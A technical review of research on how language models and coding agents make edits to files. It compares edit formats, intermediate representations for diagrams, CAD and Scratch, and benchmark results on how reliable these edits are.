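In a Hacker News discussion, the developer Simon Willison objected that reading and rewriting a file with tools is "just round-tripping with an extra step". Modern coding agents often use more precise tools. In *datasette-agent-edit 0.1a0*, Willison (2026) describes one kind that replaces an exact piece of text and fails if that text appears more than once. The next section compares such edit formats.

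This is a fair objection to applying the result to agents in general, but exact replacement works best for small, local changes, and many DELEGATE-52 tasks rearrange the whole document. Another commenter, who develops coding agents, doubted that search-and-replace is more accurate than a full rewrite. Neither commenter reported scores from running the benchmark with better tools. Others pointed out that the study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether a person making the same twenty edits would do better.

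Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* acknowledges some of these limits. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work with little human checking, not a measure of general ability, completed tasks or user satisfaction. It reports a loss of 19% to 34% over twenty edits for strong models, but an average of less than 1% for Python. It also says commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools, but gives no measurements of such systems.

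When ordinary software can update the data, using it instead of the model can improve accuracy. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, November 2026) compared two versions of a travel assistant that finds flights and then narrows the list as the user asks. In the first, the model wrote out the table of flights again after each request. In the second, the model only translated the request into filter settings, and ordinary software applied them to a stored table. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 45.7% of answers were entirely correct in the first version, compared with 92.3% in the second.

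The length of the table mattered more than the length of the conversation. When the model rewrote the table, its success rate fell from 83% with five rows to 6% with 100, while the other version made no mistakes. A separate experiment found no clear effect of how late in the conversation a request came. Errors still carried over, because the model used its own faulty tables in later answers. Hoang works for the company that runs the assistant. Filtering a list is also much easier to hand over to software than most of the edits in DELEGATE-52.

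### Web interfaces revised five times

In ordinary work, each request usually adds to the last, whereas DELEGATE-52 later reverses every change. *EVOGENUI-BENCH* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests cumulative edits with 150 tasks in which a model builds a web interface, such as a simulator for steering a drone in the wind, and then revises it four times. At each turn, the model gets the latest code and a new request, and must return the complete code with all earlier features that are still needed.

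A second model, MiMo-V2.5, operates the finished interface in a browser and rates its appearance, its behaviour, and the accuracy of the first model's description of its work. A turn passes only if all three ratings are at least 4 out of 5. The last column of the table gives retention, which is how often a turn passed when the previous turn had passed.

| Model | Turns passed | All five turns passed | Retention |
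|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 37.3% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.7% | 21.3% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.1% | 13.3% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 44.0% | 7.3% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.7% | 4.7% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.6% | 6.7% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 23.2% | 2.0% | 42.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 21.1% | 1.3% | 48.5% |
| All models | 42.7% | 11.8% | 66.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 passed three-quarters of its turns but completed just over a third of the tasks without a failure. If its turns had passed or failed independently, it would have completed only 23.4% of the tasks, so its failures clustered in certain tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on DELEGATE-52, did badly here, which suggests that preserving a document and building a working interface are different skills.

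The pass rate for all models was similar in the first two turns, then fell to 39.4% in the third and 35.1% in the fourth. Part of the decline came from turns that couldn't run because the model had returned unusable code earlier. These turns counted as failures and made up 11.5% of the total.

Retention was lowest, at 52.4%, for interfaces that had to stay synchronized with an outside system, such as a database of festival bookings. These tasks also had the most requirements, about 12 per turn, compared with 3 for interfaces that mainly present information.

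Peng and colleagues examined 110 failures that occurred after a successful turn. In 58 of them (53%), the model had damaged an earlier feature. In the other 52, the earlier features still worked and only the new request had failed. If that sample is typical, models damaged an earlier feature in about 18% of their revisions to a working interface.

The team also sorted 2,750 failed turns by their main cause:

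| Cause | Failures | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information architecture | 859 (31%) | The content is badly organised or unreadable |
| Derived-state propagation | 586 (21%) | A value changes, but displays that depend on it don't |
| Affordance binding | 460 (17%) | A button or other control is visible but does nothing |
| Requirement decomposition | 410 (15%) | The model leaves out a condition or a step |
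| External-state grounding | 289 (11%) | The interface contradicts the outside system |
| Domain representation | 146 (5%) | The model misrepresents the subject of the task |

The second cause resembles incomplete propagation but appears while the interface is running. In the drone simulator, Claude Opus 4.7 added a panel that let the user adjust a control setting and run a gust test. The number for the setting changed, but the test results stayed the same whatever the user entered, so the panel would have looked correct in a screenshot.

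None of the six causes covers the loss of an earlier feature, so the counts can't show how such losses happen. The figures for complete tasks are also approximate, because the judge agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on only 86.7% of the turns they checked. If its mistakes were independent from turn to turn, it would misjudge at least one turn in about half of the five-turn tasks.

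## Ways for a model to write its edit

A model can write only the change and let software apply it, instead of rewriting the whole file. This protects the rest of the text, but the software has to find where the change belongs, and that step can fail.

### Four formats for one change

This Python file calculates the area of a carpet and its price at £1 per square metre:

```python
def area(w, h):
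    return w * h
def price(w, h):
    return w * h
```

The request is "add a £5 delivery charge to the price". Only the last line has to change.

In a full rewrite, the model writes all four lines again, with `+ 5` at the end of the last one. The software only has to save the result, so it can't put the change in the wrong place. But the model can drop or alter any line as it copies, and the amount of text it has to write grows with the length of the file instead of the size of the change.

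A unified diff marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. Unmarked lines are context.

```diff
@@ -3,2 +3,2 @@
 def price(w, h):
-    return w * h
+    return w * h + 5
```

The header means that the passage starts at line 3 and is two lines long, both before and after the change. The model doesn't have to copy the rest of the file, but it must count lines correctly. If it writes 1 instead of 3, and the software follows the number without checking the context, the new `price` function overwrites `area`. The old `price` function remains further down, and Python uses the later definition, so the delivery charge is missing as well.

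A search-and-replace block has no line numbers. The model quotes the old text and then gives the new text:

```text
SEARCH
    return w * h
REPLACE
    return w * h + 5
```

The quoted line occurs twice here. If the software changes the first match, it adds the delivery charge to the area. Also quoting `def price(w, h):` would make the match unique. If the model misquotes the line as `return w*h`, nothing matches and the edit fails.

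The model can also refer to unchanged lines by number and write only the new text:

```text
copy lines 1-3
write "    return w * h + 5"
```

The software copies the lines, so the model can't misspell them. But if the range ends one line early, at line 2, the line `def price(w, h):` disappears and the program no longer has a price function.

### The same model trained on different formats

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared edit formats in *To Diff or Not to Diff?* by training copies of the same small models on the same edits, using a different format for each copy. The table shows the average share of tasks that two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder solved on four Python benchmarks.

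| Format | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 57.1% | 63.9% |
| Diff by line number, no context | 14.1% | 23.1% |
| Same, with numbered lines in the input | 31.1% | 42.6% |
| Diff by line number, three context lines | 33.2% | 42.0% |
| Same, with numbered lines in the input | 37.7% | 48.5% |
| Diff by quoted text, shortest unique quotation | 45.7% | 54.4% |
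| Diff by quoted text, at least three context lines | 54.4% | 62.2% |
| Complete blocks, such as a loop | 56.0% | 64.1% |
| Complete functions | 57.3% | 64.9% |

Numbering the input lines helped, but even the best line-number diffs scored 15 to 19 points lower than rewriting the whole file. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap to models' difficulty in producing exact numbers. Numbering the input solves only part of the problem, because the model must state the new passage's length in the diff header before writing the passage.

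Some of the gap comes from the test. The software ignored the context lines and placed edits by line number alone, so nearly every edit applied, and many of them damaged the code. A standard patch tool checks the context and could have moved some of these edits to the right place and rejected others.

The layout of the change mattered too. The smaller model solved 54.4% of the tasks when it gave the old passage and then the new one, but 45.1% when it mixed kept, removed and added lines, as a unified diff does.

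### Rewriting a block or a function

Cheng and colleagues suspected that diffs by quoted text still fell short because they consist of fragments. Models learn mostly from complete code, and a passage that starts halfway through a loop looks unnatural. Their two new formats, BlockDiff and FuncDiff, have the model replace a complete unit of code. To prepare training examples, software expanded each change to the smallest block or function that contained it, and then further if the same text occurred elsewhere in the file. In the carpet example, the model would rewrite the whole `price` function.

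Both Qwen models did slightly better writing complete functions than writing whole files, but DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did slightly worse (50.8% against 52.2%). The two formats are probably about equally accurate.

A diff isn't always shorter than the whole file, because the model has to write both the old passage and the new one. AdaEdit therefore trains models to choose between the two formats, using whichever is shorter for each training example. The diff was shorter in only 19% to 24% of the main training examples, most of which were short pieces of code.

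The next table covers the 80 CanItEdit problems with more than 300 tokens of code, again for the smaller Qwen model.

| Format | Solved | Average output in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 39.8% | 648 |
| Functions | 40.8% | 547 |
| Functions or whole file | 40.7% | 482 |
| Blocks or whole file | 37.9% | 466 |
| Quoted text with context, or whole file | 33.0% | 433 |

The paper reports a saving of over 30% on long code with no loss of accuracy. On these problems, choosing between functions and whole files saved 26%. Only quoting text saved more than 30%, and its solve rate was almost 7 percentage points lower. The saving would probably be larger in everyday work, because the files in EDIT-Bench are much longer than 300 tokens.

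Strong models don't reliably choose the shorter format, even when told to. With instructions and one example, GPT-5 picked the shorter of the block format and the whole file 57% of the time, compared with 91% for the trained 7-billion-parameter model.

### Writing a known edit in each format

*Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) tested edit formats without a model. Software compared each original with its correct edited version, wrote the difference in every format, applied it to the original, and checked whether the result matched the edited version. The 97 edits were to prose documents and short Python and JavaScript programs.

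| Format | Average tokens | Prose reproduced | Python reproduced | JavaScript reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 274 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unified diff | 68 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Search and replace | 48 | 81% | 94% | 91% |
| Copying by line number | 48 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All 11 failures with search and replace happened because the quoted text occurred more than once and the software changed the first match. Many of them would have been avoided if the script had quoted more text, and a stricter rule for multiple matches would have turned the rest into error messages.

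This test excludes the mistakes a model makes when writing an edit. The unified diff scores 100% here but did so badly in the training experiment because a script, unlike a model, never miscounts lines or misquotes code. To see how precise a model would have to be, Liu randomly moved each end of the copied ranges by up to one line. Across a larger set of 482 edits, the share with exactly the right result fell from 100% to 15.5%.

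A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on at most 385 examples of the copying format reproduced the reference fix exactly in only 12% to 17% of its attempts at Python bugs. Exact reproduction is a strict standard, but the model also got both ends of a copied range wrong in 64% to 75% of attempts. Liu reports 80% for GPT-5-mini when its prompt described a version of the format, so the difficulty may be partly due to the small model.

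Copying a long passage is faster than generating it because it takes one step instead of one step per token. About 94% of the text in the correct results lay in lines that the software could copy. Liu calculates that output could be up to 13 times faster overall, but only if the model always chose the right lines.

### Edits to a file that has since changed

An agent may read a file, change something near the top, and then apply an edit based on the old version. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) took 640 correct edits to Python files and simulated this by adding or removing lines above the target or changing the indentation. If the software rejects the edit, the agent gets an error and can try again. In a silent failure, the software changes the wrong text and reports success.

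| How the software finds the place | Correct after the file changed | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, applied by a standard tool | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Range of line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

When the file hadn't changed, every format in the table worked perfectly except naming the function to replace. With that format, 12.7% of edits replaced another function with the same name.

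Unified diffs were safe here because the standard tool, GNU patch, compares the context lines with the file before it changes anything. Exact quotation was safe only because the software did not apply an edit when the quoted text matched several places. When the software used the first match instead, 2.0% of the edits were made in the wrong place without warning.

Approximate matching recovered nearly all the edits. But when one edit changed several separate passages, the quotations were shorter and easier to confuse, and silent failures rose to 39.3%. Althoubi also built a stricter version that requires 90% similarity and a clear lead over the next-best match. It failed silently once in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the single-passage edits to changed files, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching. The changes to the files were artificial, so these rates don't show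 how often agents have this problem in practice.

### What coding agents use

Search and replace is common in current agents. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of open-source agents, reports that OpenHands, SWE-agent, OpenCode and OpenAI's Codex CLI use some form of text replacement, while Gemini CLI and Cline use a tool that writes files.

Developers also match the format to the model. For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven agents released by July 2026. Aider has 13 registered formats, including some for questions or planning, and selects one based on the model. OpenCode gives GPT models a patch format and removes their search-and-replace tool.

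Outdated quotations are a known problem, and Mistral's agent is instructed never to edit a file it hasn't read in the current session. According to its description, OpenCode's editing tool returns an error when an agent tries this, but Barbaste and colleagues found no such check in the code.

Some agents use very loose matching when a quotation doesn't match the text exactly. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a tool that tries nine rules in turn, starting with an exact match. One of the later rules looks for passages that have the same first and last lines as the quotation. If it finds several, it accepts one whose middle section has a similarity score as low as 0.3. Such a rule could clearly select the wrong passage, though the score may not be directly comparable with the 90% that Althoubi required.

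Some models still use line numbers. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft describes a model that gives a line number and must also quote at least one line to delete. To insert text, it deletes a neighbouring line and writes it back with the new text. Microsoft says early experiments showed fewer off-by-one line numbers, but gives no rate. It also reports 59% less output in a live trial. That trial replaced a three-model system with a two-model system, so the format alone may not explain the reduction.

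### How often edit calls fail

*CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared search and replace with tools that let the model read and replace a function or class by name. It counted the error messages from the editing tools while agents worked on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Failed edits per task, quoted text | Failed edits per task, named code | Solved, quoted text | Solved, named code |
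|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.13 | 0.25 | 60.4% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.91 | 0.22 | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.91 | 1.09 | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 10.2 | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2 | 12.0 | 13.2% | 13.0% |

When GPT-5 named the code it was editing, it had 88% fewer failed edits but solved only 1.2 percentage points more tasks, so it had usually recovered from failed edits without the names. GPT-5-nano's edits failed slightly more often when it named the code, but it solved twice as many tasks because it finished without changing anything in only 36 tasks, down from 233. All six models date from 2025.

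The editing tool alone does not explain the improvement. GPT-5-mini solved 60.6% of the tasks with only the new reading tool and 56.8% with only the new editing tool, compared with 60.4% originally. The cause of the failed edits is unclear. Kim and colleagues attribute them to quotations that matched several times or not at all, but report that the logs contain no error message for either case.

Weaker models can have great difficulty with the edit format itself. *SWE-Tester* (Soni, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) asked open models to add tests for reported bugs, using search-and-replace blocks. Llama-3.1-8B produced a usable patch in 18% of tasks, even though software could choose from 32 attempts at each. Training on such patches raised this to 85%. Usable patches can still be incorrect. After training, Gemma-3-12B produced usable patches in 91% of tasks, but its tests reproduced the bug in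 only 8%.

An easier format can help without extra training. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a small study of long R files, gemma3 and llama3.1 almost never wrote a valid edit block. When the models only had to return the corrected functions, which software then swapped in by name, they were right in nearly every run where the review comments were tied to the code.

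Whether an agent soon tries another edit after one fails depends partly on the harness, the software that runs the model and its tools. In *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026), two harnesses had editing errors on the same 61 tasks. The agent tried another edit within three actions on 23 of those tasks with one harness and on 51 with the other.

### Does a local format keep an edit local?

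If the software finds the right passage and replaces only that, all the other text stays identical. Telling the model to "keep the rest unchanged" can't guarantee this. Even a correctly placed replacement can change how the unedited code behaves. For example, adding a £5 delivery charge to the `price` function affects every invoice that calls it. If another part of the program already adds a delivery charge, customers pay for delivery twice.

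The guarantee also covers only the text outside the passage, so the model can still damage anything inside it. Rewriting complete functions makes the passage longer, but models find complete functions easier to write. A search block that quotes the whole file leaves no text protected, and the agents in DELEGATE-52 often wrote out whole files even though they had editing tools.

No edit format can detect whether the model has chosen the right target. If the model quotes the `area` function exactly and adds the delivery charge there, the quotation matches only one place and the edit applies without an error, but the price is wrong. A diff also doesn't make an unnamed shape in a drawing easier to identify, although changing the file's notation might. The agents in *Coherence Collapse* edited by text replacement and still changed the wrong function in the right file. Some wrote a nearly correct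 fix, then overwrote or spoiled it with a later, equally local edit.

The software can't detect omissions either. If the model forgets one of five changes, it writes four valid blocks and the software applies them all. Local formats can also cause omissions. In WebCompass, the software discarded any block it couldn't match, so a change could be lost after the model had written it. A full rewrite can't lose a change this way.

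It is also unclear how much local formats reduce accidental changes in practice. Cheng and colleagues scored edits with tests, which miss many such changes, and Liu and Althoubi started from edits that were already correct. To answer this directly, a study would need to have the same strong model make the same edits in each format, and count changes outside the target separately.

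## Editing an intermediate representation instead of the raw file

A model that edits by diff or by search and replace still has to read and write the file's own notation. If that notation makes the target hard to find or change, the model can instead edit an intermediate representation, a simpler structured description of the same file. Software parses the file into this representation and converts the edited version back.

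Take part of a business process diagram, a flow chart of the steps in a company's work. The standard file format is BPMN, which is written in XML:

```xml
<task id="t1" name="Check order"/>
<task id="t2" name="Print invoice"/>
<task id="t3" name="Ship goods"/>
<sequenceFlow id="f1" sourceRef="t1" targetRef="t2"/>
<sequenceFlow id="f2" sourceRef="t2" targetRef="t3"/>
```

The request is "stop printing invoices". Deleting the second task isn't enough, because both arrows still refer to it. The model also has to remove one arrow and redirect the other. In JSON, a common notation for lists and named values, the order of the list can stand for the order of the steps:

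```json
[{"id": "t1", "label": "Check order"},
 {"id": "t2", "label": "Print invoice"},
 {"id": "t3", "label": "Ship goods"}]
```

Now the model only has to delete one entry, and software draws the arrows.

The case for this approach rests on three assumptions:

1. The raw notation hides the structure that matters for the edit, and this causes mistakes.
2. The simpler notation shows that structure in a form the model can use.
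3. Converting the file there and back loses nothing that the user wants to keep.

The last two pull against each other, since a notation usually becomes simpler by leaving things out.

### Process diagrams edited as JSON

*BPMN Assistant* (Licardo, Tanković and Etinger, 2026) presents a system that shows the model a process diagram in a JSON notation like the one above. The model calls functions that add, delete, move or update an element or redirect a branch, instead of rewriting the JSON. Software then carries out the change and reconnects the neighbouring steps. A validator checks the structure, for example that no two elements share an identifier, and returns any error to the model for correction.

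The team wrote 40 edit requests and compared this system with models that rewrote the whole XML file. An edit succeeded if the output was valid and a human expert judged that it fulfilled the request.

| Model | JSON and functions | Raw XML |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83% | 75% |
| GPT-5 mini | 73% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50% | 8% |
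| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38% | 25% |
| Average | 59% | 45% |

Each request is worth 2.5 points, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead with JSON comes from a single edit. DeepSeek V3 improved more, from 3 successful edits to 20, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best at editing XML, did not improve. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap may be smaller for current ones.

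Licardo and colleagues attribute the gain to XML's long tags and easily broken references, but the comparison changed more than the notation. The JSON system also had the editing functions and worked examples in its prompt, while the XML models faced the risks of rewriting the whole file. Isolating the effect of notation would have required a third group that either rewrote the whole diagram in JSON or edited XML through the same functions.

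In a second experiment, the same nine models created 60 diagrams from scratch in each notation, without editing functions. The average similarity to the correct diagram was 0.72 with JSON and 0.70 with XML. Only 2 of the 540 JSON diagrams were unusable, compared with 11 of the XML diagrams. The small difference in similarity suggests that the functions contributed much of the gain in editing. However, the models didn't have to find anything in an existing diagram, which is where a clearer notation should help most.

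### Naming a change is not enough

The editing functions make the model choose from a short list of operations, then carry out the chosen one. Klievtsova, Kampik and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Process Model Redesign*, tested a system that only restricts the choice of operation.

One method for editing BPMN process diagrams uses 18 change patterns, which are standard alterations such as inserting a step or putting one inside a loop. The patterns come from a published catalogue, with some added and those that don't fit BPMN removed. The model first matches the user's request to a pattern, then restates the request as a clear instance of that pattern, and finally rewrites the diagram.

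For each pattern, 64 people looked at a diagram before and after the change and described the difference in their own words. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large then tried to make the change from each description, both directly and through the patterns. An attempt succeeded only if the result matched the expected diagram exactly. The table gives the three models' average success rate on six of the changes.

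| Change | Edited directly | Through patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a step | 93% | 65% |
| Insert a step | 90% | 81% |
| Swap two steps | 90% | 72% |
| Delete a step | 79% | 69% |
| Move a step | 40% | 28% |
| Repeat a step, checking a condition first | 6% | 3% |

Across all 18 changes, success was about 12 points lower with the patterns. Part of the loss came from gaps in the list. A quarter of the requests to replace a step matched no pattern, often because people had written "rename", which wasn't one of the 18. Other rejections were reasonable. The request "Add task E" doesn't specify a position for the task, so the pattern system stopped. A model editing directly could guess, and with only about four tasks in a diagram, it would sometimes be right.

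The models also failed after choosing the right pattern. In 70% of the requests to put a step inside a conditional branch, they identified the pattern and restated the request but still built the wrong diagram. They did the same in 43% of the requests to move a step.

Klievtsova and colleagues suggest that ordinary software should apply the pattern once the model has identified it. The BPMN Assistant functions already work this way, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which both studies tested, gained 25 and 12 points respectively with them. The two studies used different requests and diagrams, so comparing them gives only indirect evidence that the software's part matters more than the list of operations. The small diagrams also favoured direct editing, because the relevant elements are easy to find in a raw file with four tasks.

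### Names instead of coordinates

In computer-aided design (CAD), a program builds a part through a series of operations, and later operations depend on earlier ones. To bevel an edge, the program has to identify it, which programs for CadQuery, a Python tool, often do by position. If someone changes an earlier operation, the edge can move, and the bevel then fails or ends up in the wrong place.

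*LLM4CAD-Editor* (Sun and Sha, 2026) uses a notation that refers to each edge or face by the operation that created it. In one example, a bevel applies to the top face of `revolve_1`, a shape made by rotating an outline around an axis. When the model changes the angle of rotation, the bevel stays on that face without further edits. The model therefore has fewer dependent changes to remember.

This notation had not appeared in any model's training data, so Sun and Sha trained Qwen3-32B on 32,139 editing instructions and tested it on 3,000 more. Software made the examples by changing a number in an existing program or deleting an operation along with everything that depended on it. Reversing a deletion gave an example of an addition. Another model then described each edit at up to three levels of detail.

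| Level of instruction | Example | Programs that ran | Overlap with target | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Replace the rounded edge of radius 0.05 with a bevel of 0.05 | 96.3% | 0.935 | 0.18 |
| Operation | Replace the rounded edge with a bevel | 93.3% | 0.871 | 0.58 |
| Functional | Give the base bevelled edges so that it is easier to assemble | 90.9% | 0.708 | 2.86 |

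The overlap is the volume the two shapes share, divided by the volume they cover together. The last column is the average number of operations someone would have to add, remove or replace to reach the reference program.

The overlap scores look better than they should for two reasons. First, they cover only programs that ran, and counting the others as zero lowers the scores to about 0.90, 0.81 and 0.64. Second, missing a small edit barely lowers the overlap. A bevel one unit deep along one edge of a ten-unit cube removes 0.5% of the volume, so a model that left the cube untouched would score 0.995. The scores would be easier to interpret alongside those of the unedited shapes. In Nishina and Matsui's emoji tests, the unedited originals scored better than the models' edits on most measures.

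For functional instructions, the overlap may be low simply because the model produced a different good design. A judge model, Llama 3.2 Vision, therefore compared pictures of the part before and after the edit, and gave 82% of the functional edits the top mark of 5. In Reux and colleagues' tests, a model of the same name rejected about half of the correct drawings it saw, so these marks are weak evidence. The reported average mark of 4.375 is also inconsistent with the distribution, because 82% of the marks at 5 and 14% at 4 would make the average at least 4.70.

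### Notation or training?

Sun and Sha also compared their notation with CadQuery. They took 3,000 programs in each notation, gave a model one of 20 general instructions for each, and counted how many edited programs ran. They conclude that named features make editing more robust. But they trained the model for one notation and not for the other, reasoning that it already knew Python. Their experiment fills only two of the four cells needed to separate the two effects:

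| Notation | Ordinary model | Model trained to edit in that notation |
|---|---|---|
| CadQuery (Python) | 58.4% | Not tested |
| Named features | Not tested | 82.5% |

The 24-point gap could come from the notation, the training, or both. The programs with named features also used a wider range of operations, which probably made them harder to edit and narrowed the gap. The test didn't check whether the edit was right, so a model that returned a working program unchanged would have passed.

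A few hand-checked examples support the notation itself. Asked to select the vertical edges of a block in CadQuery, the model defined a box around them that was too small, so it selected nothing and caused an error. With named features, it could refer to the edges directly. Names help a model refer to existing parts, but it still has to work out where to put new ones. When an instruction to put a cone on the block didn't say where to draw the outline, the cone floated above the block in both notations.

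A fair test would train copies of the same model on the same edits in each notation, as Cheng and colleagues did for edit formats. *TIER* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a different task, calling software functions. Models learned to write calls as JSON, as XML or directly, with the same training rewards. On a test of correct syntax, JSON scored 85.9%, XML 84.7% and direct calls 68.0%. On tasks that took several turns, JSON scored 39.1%, XML 31.4% and direct calls 39.0%. So notation can affect results when the training is the same, but how much it helps depends on the task. NetlistBench tested two models without extra training, and rewriting the circuits in a Python-based notation helped one slightly and the other not at all.

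### What makes a notation easier

JSON isn't always simpler. Scratch, a programming language for beginners, represents commands as coloured blocks and stores them as JSON. In *LitterBox+*, Fein, Obermüller and Fraser (2025) convert this JSON into scratchblocks, a plain-text notation used on Scratch forums. They expect models to handle it better because it lists the commands in order and probably appeared in the models' training data. The JSON notation for process diagrams also lists steps in order, so the benefit in both cases may come from the order rather than the choice of JSON or text.

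Another reason to switch to an intermediate representation is that its syntax can be more familiar to the model. *Less Is More* (2026) notes that models struggle with specialised languages in general, and has them fill in a JSON form that ordinary code turns into a query for a program-analysis tool. An unfamiliar representation can also work, as the CAD notation shows, but it requires training a model to use it.

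A shorter notation can be harder to read. *Repository Intelligence Graph* (2026) describes a JSON map of a software project that coding agents use to find their way around. In preliminary tests, its developers replaced most repeated names and paths with very short codes, listed in a table. This saved tokens, but the agents had more trouble interpreting the structure and their scores fell, so the developers went back to explicit names.

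### Slides, where neither route was enough

*PPTArena* (Ofengenden, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested edits to 100 real PowerPoint decks. The requests average 13 operations each. In one, the model must match every image with its caption across several slides, rearrange the pairs, update the titles and make all the images the same size.

Their agent, PPTPilot, first converts the deck into a JSON summary of the shapes, text and layout of each slide. A small model, GPT-5 nano, reads the summary and the request, picks the slides to change, and chooses one of two routes. On the first, GPT-5.2 writes a Python program that edits the deck through a library called python-pptx. On the second, it changes the deck's XML. The model therefore reads a simplified version of the deck, but doesn't edit that version. (A system can also limit the model to a small set of slide-editing tools, as in EditPPT, which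 the next section describes.)

The team tried each route alone, and had a judge model score the results from 0 to 5.

| Version of the agent | Following instructions | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| XML only | 0.95 | 2.85 |
| Python only | 2.06 | 2.73 |
| Either route | 2.36 | 2.69 |
| Either route, up to three rounds | 2.84 | 3.21 |

The low score for XML alone supports the first assumption, that raw notation causes mistakes. The XML-only version did worst on changes to a whole deck, where the model has to edit many long files without breaking any of them. Its high visual score may only mean that slides with few changes still look tidy.

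The Python route, however, doesn't satisfy the third assumption, because it gives little control over themes and slide masters, the templates that set the look of many slides at once. PPTPilot made 34% of the edits through the XML for this kind of reason. With direct access to the templates, the agent sometimes changed a master when the request concerned a single slide, which can alter every slide that uses the template.

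All four versions use the JSON summary, so the experiment doesn't show how much parsing the deck helps. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, PPTPilot scored 2.45 for following instructions and ChatGPT scored 1.97. Both used GPT-5.2, but ChatGPT received only the file and the request, while PPTPilot also had screenshots and could revise its work. The best score for following instructions in the table is only 2.84 out of 5, and the full agent scored lower in the main results, at 2.57.

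### Getting the edit back into the file

A system can either build a new file from the edited representation or merge the changes into the original file.

Licardo and colleagues build a new file after each edit. Their JSON notation doesn't record where the boxes are, so a separate program lays out the whole diagram again. Deleting one step can therefore move everything else in a diagram that someone arranged by hand. The success rates don't reflect this, because the expert checked the logic of the process and not its appearance. The notation also can't express pools and lanes, which show who does each step, or data objects such as documents, so users can upload only diagrams without these elements.

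LitterBox+ instead merges the model's reply into the original project. It puts a comment with an identifier before each script, and the model is supposed to keep those comments in its reply. A parser then uses each returned script to replace the original with the same identifier. Any script that the model doesn't send back stays unchanged.

Merging depends on the model keeping the identifiers intact. Fein and colleagues found that models sometimes returned both the old and the new script and added "original version" or "modified version" to the comments, despite instructions not to change them. The software treats a script with an unknown identifier as new code, so without a correction the old script could keep running alongside its replacement. Models also invented blocks, such as `set rotation to` for Scratch's `point in direction`, and marked the ends of loops with braces. The software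 uses fixed rules to repair the most common mistakes, prompts the model up to three times to fix a script, and discards the script if errors remain. The parser covers the standard blocks, user-defined blocks and one of Scratch's extensions. Fein and colleagues give no success rates for the edits.

Some tools convert the intermediate representation into code but not back. *Athena* (Beason, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple tool in which a user plans a phone app through a map of its screens, a list of its data types and an outline of each screen. When the user asks for a change, the model updates these descriptions in that order, since the outlines depend on the other two, and then generates the code. If a programmer later changes the code, the descriptions don't change with it. In a 25-minute test, 12 people built apps with twice as many screens as they did with an ordinary chatbot,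 but they all started from scratch, so the result is weak evidence about editing an existing app.

A developer can test a conversion without running a model by converting an unedited file to the simpler intermediate form and back, then comparing the result with the original. Any difference is damage from the conversion, which would occur even if the model's edit were perfect.

### Longer prompts and more software

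The model needs an explanation of any unfamiliar notation. In the tests of process diagrams, the average edit used more than four times as much input with JSON as with XML, but less than a quarter of the output.

| Average per edit | JSON and functions | Raw XML |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 22,071 | 5,149 |
| Output tokens | 608 | 2,630 |
| Time | 20.4 seconds | 35.6 seconds |

Edits were 43% faster because models read text much more quickly than they write it. Providers typically charge three to four times as much for output as for input. At those prices, each edit would cost between 56% and 83% more with JSON, although Licardo and colleagues expect the price difference to save money. JSON would be cheaper only if output cost more than eight times as much as input, or if the provider sufficiently discounted the instructions and examples repeated in every request. Editing with the CAD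 notation avoids this extra cost because the trained model needs no examples in its prompt, but the training took almost 20 hours on eight specialised processors.

Each file format also needs its own parser and converter, and someone has to update them when the format changes. Fein and colleagues point out that extending their tool to Snap!, another block-based language, would require new converters in both directions. That work may be worthwhile for a common format with many similar files, but for an unusual file that someone wants to edit once, a model that works on the raw text may be the only practical choice.

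## Limiting what an edit may touch and checking the result

Software can reduce editing mistakes without changing the file's notation. Before the edit, it can set which part of the file the model may change and which operations it may use. Afterwards, it can compare the new file with the original and with the request.

On the shop page, one model deleted the wrong price because it had moved the Cocoa card first. If software had recorded the Coffee card as the target beforehand, the move couldn't have changed the target. The software could also have restricted the deletion to that card's price, so that the model couldn't delete the whole card.

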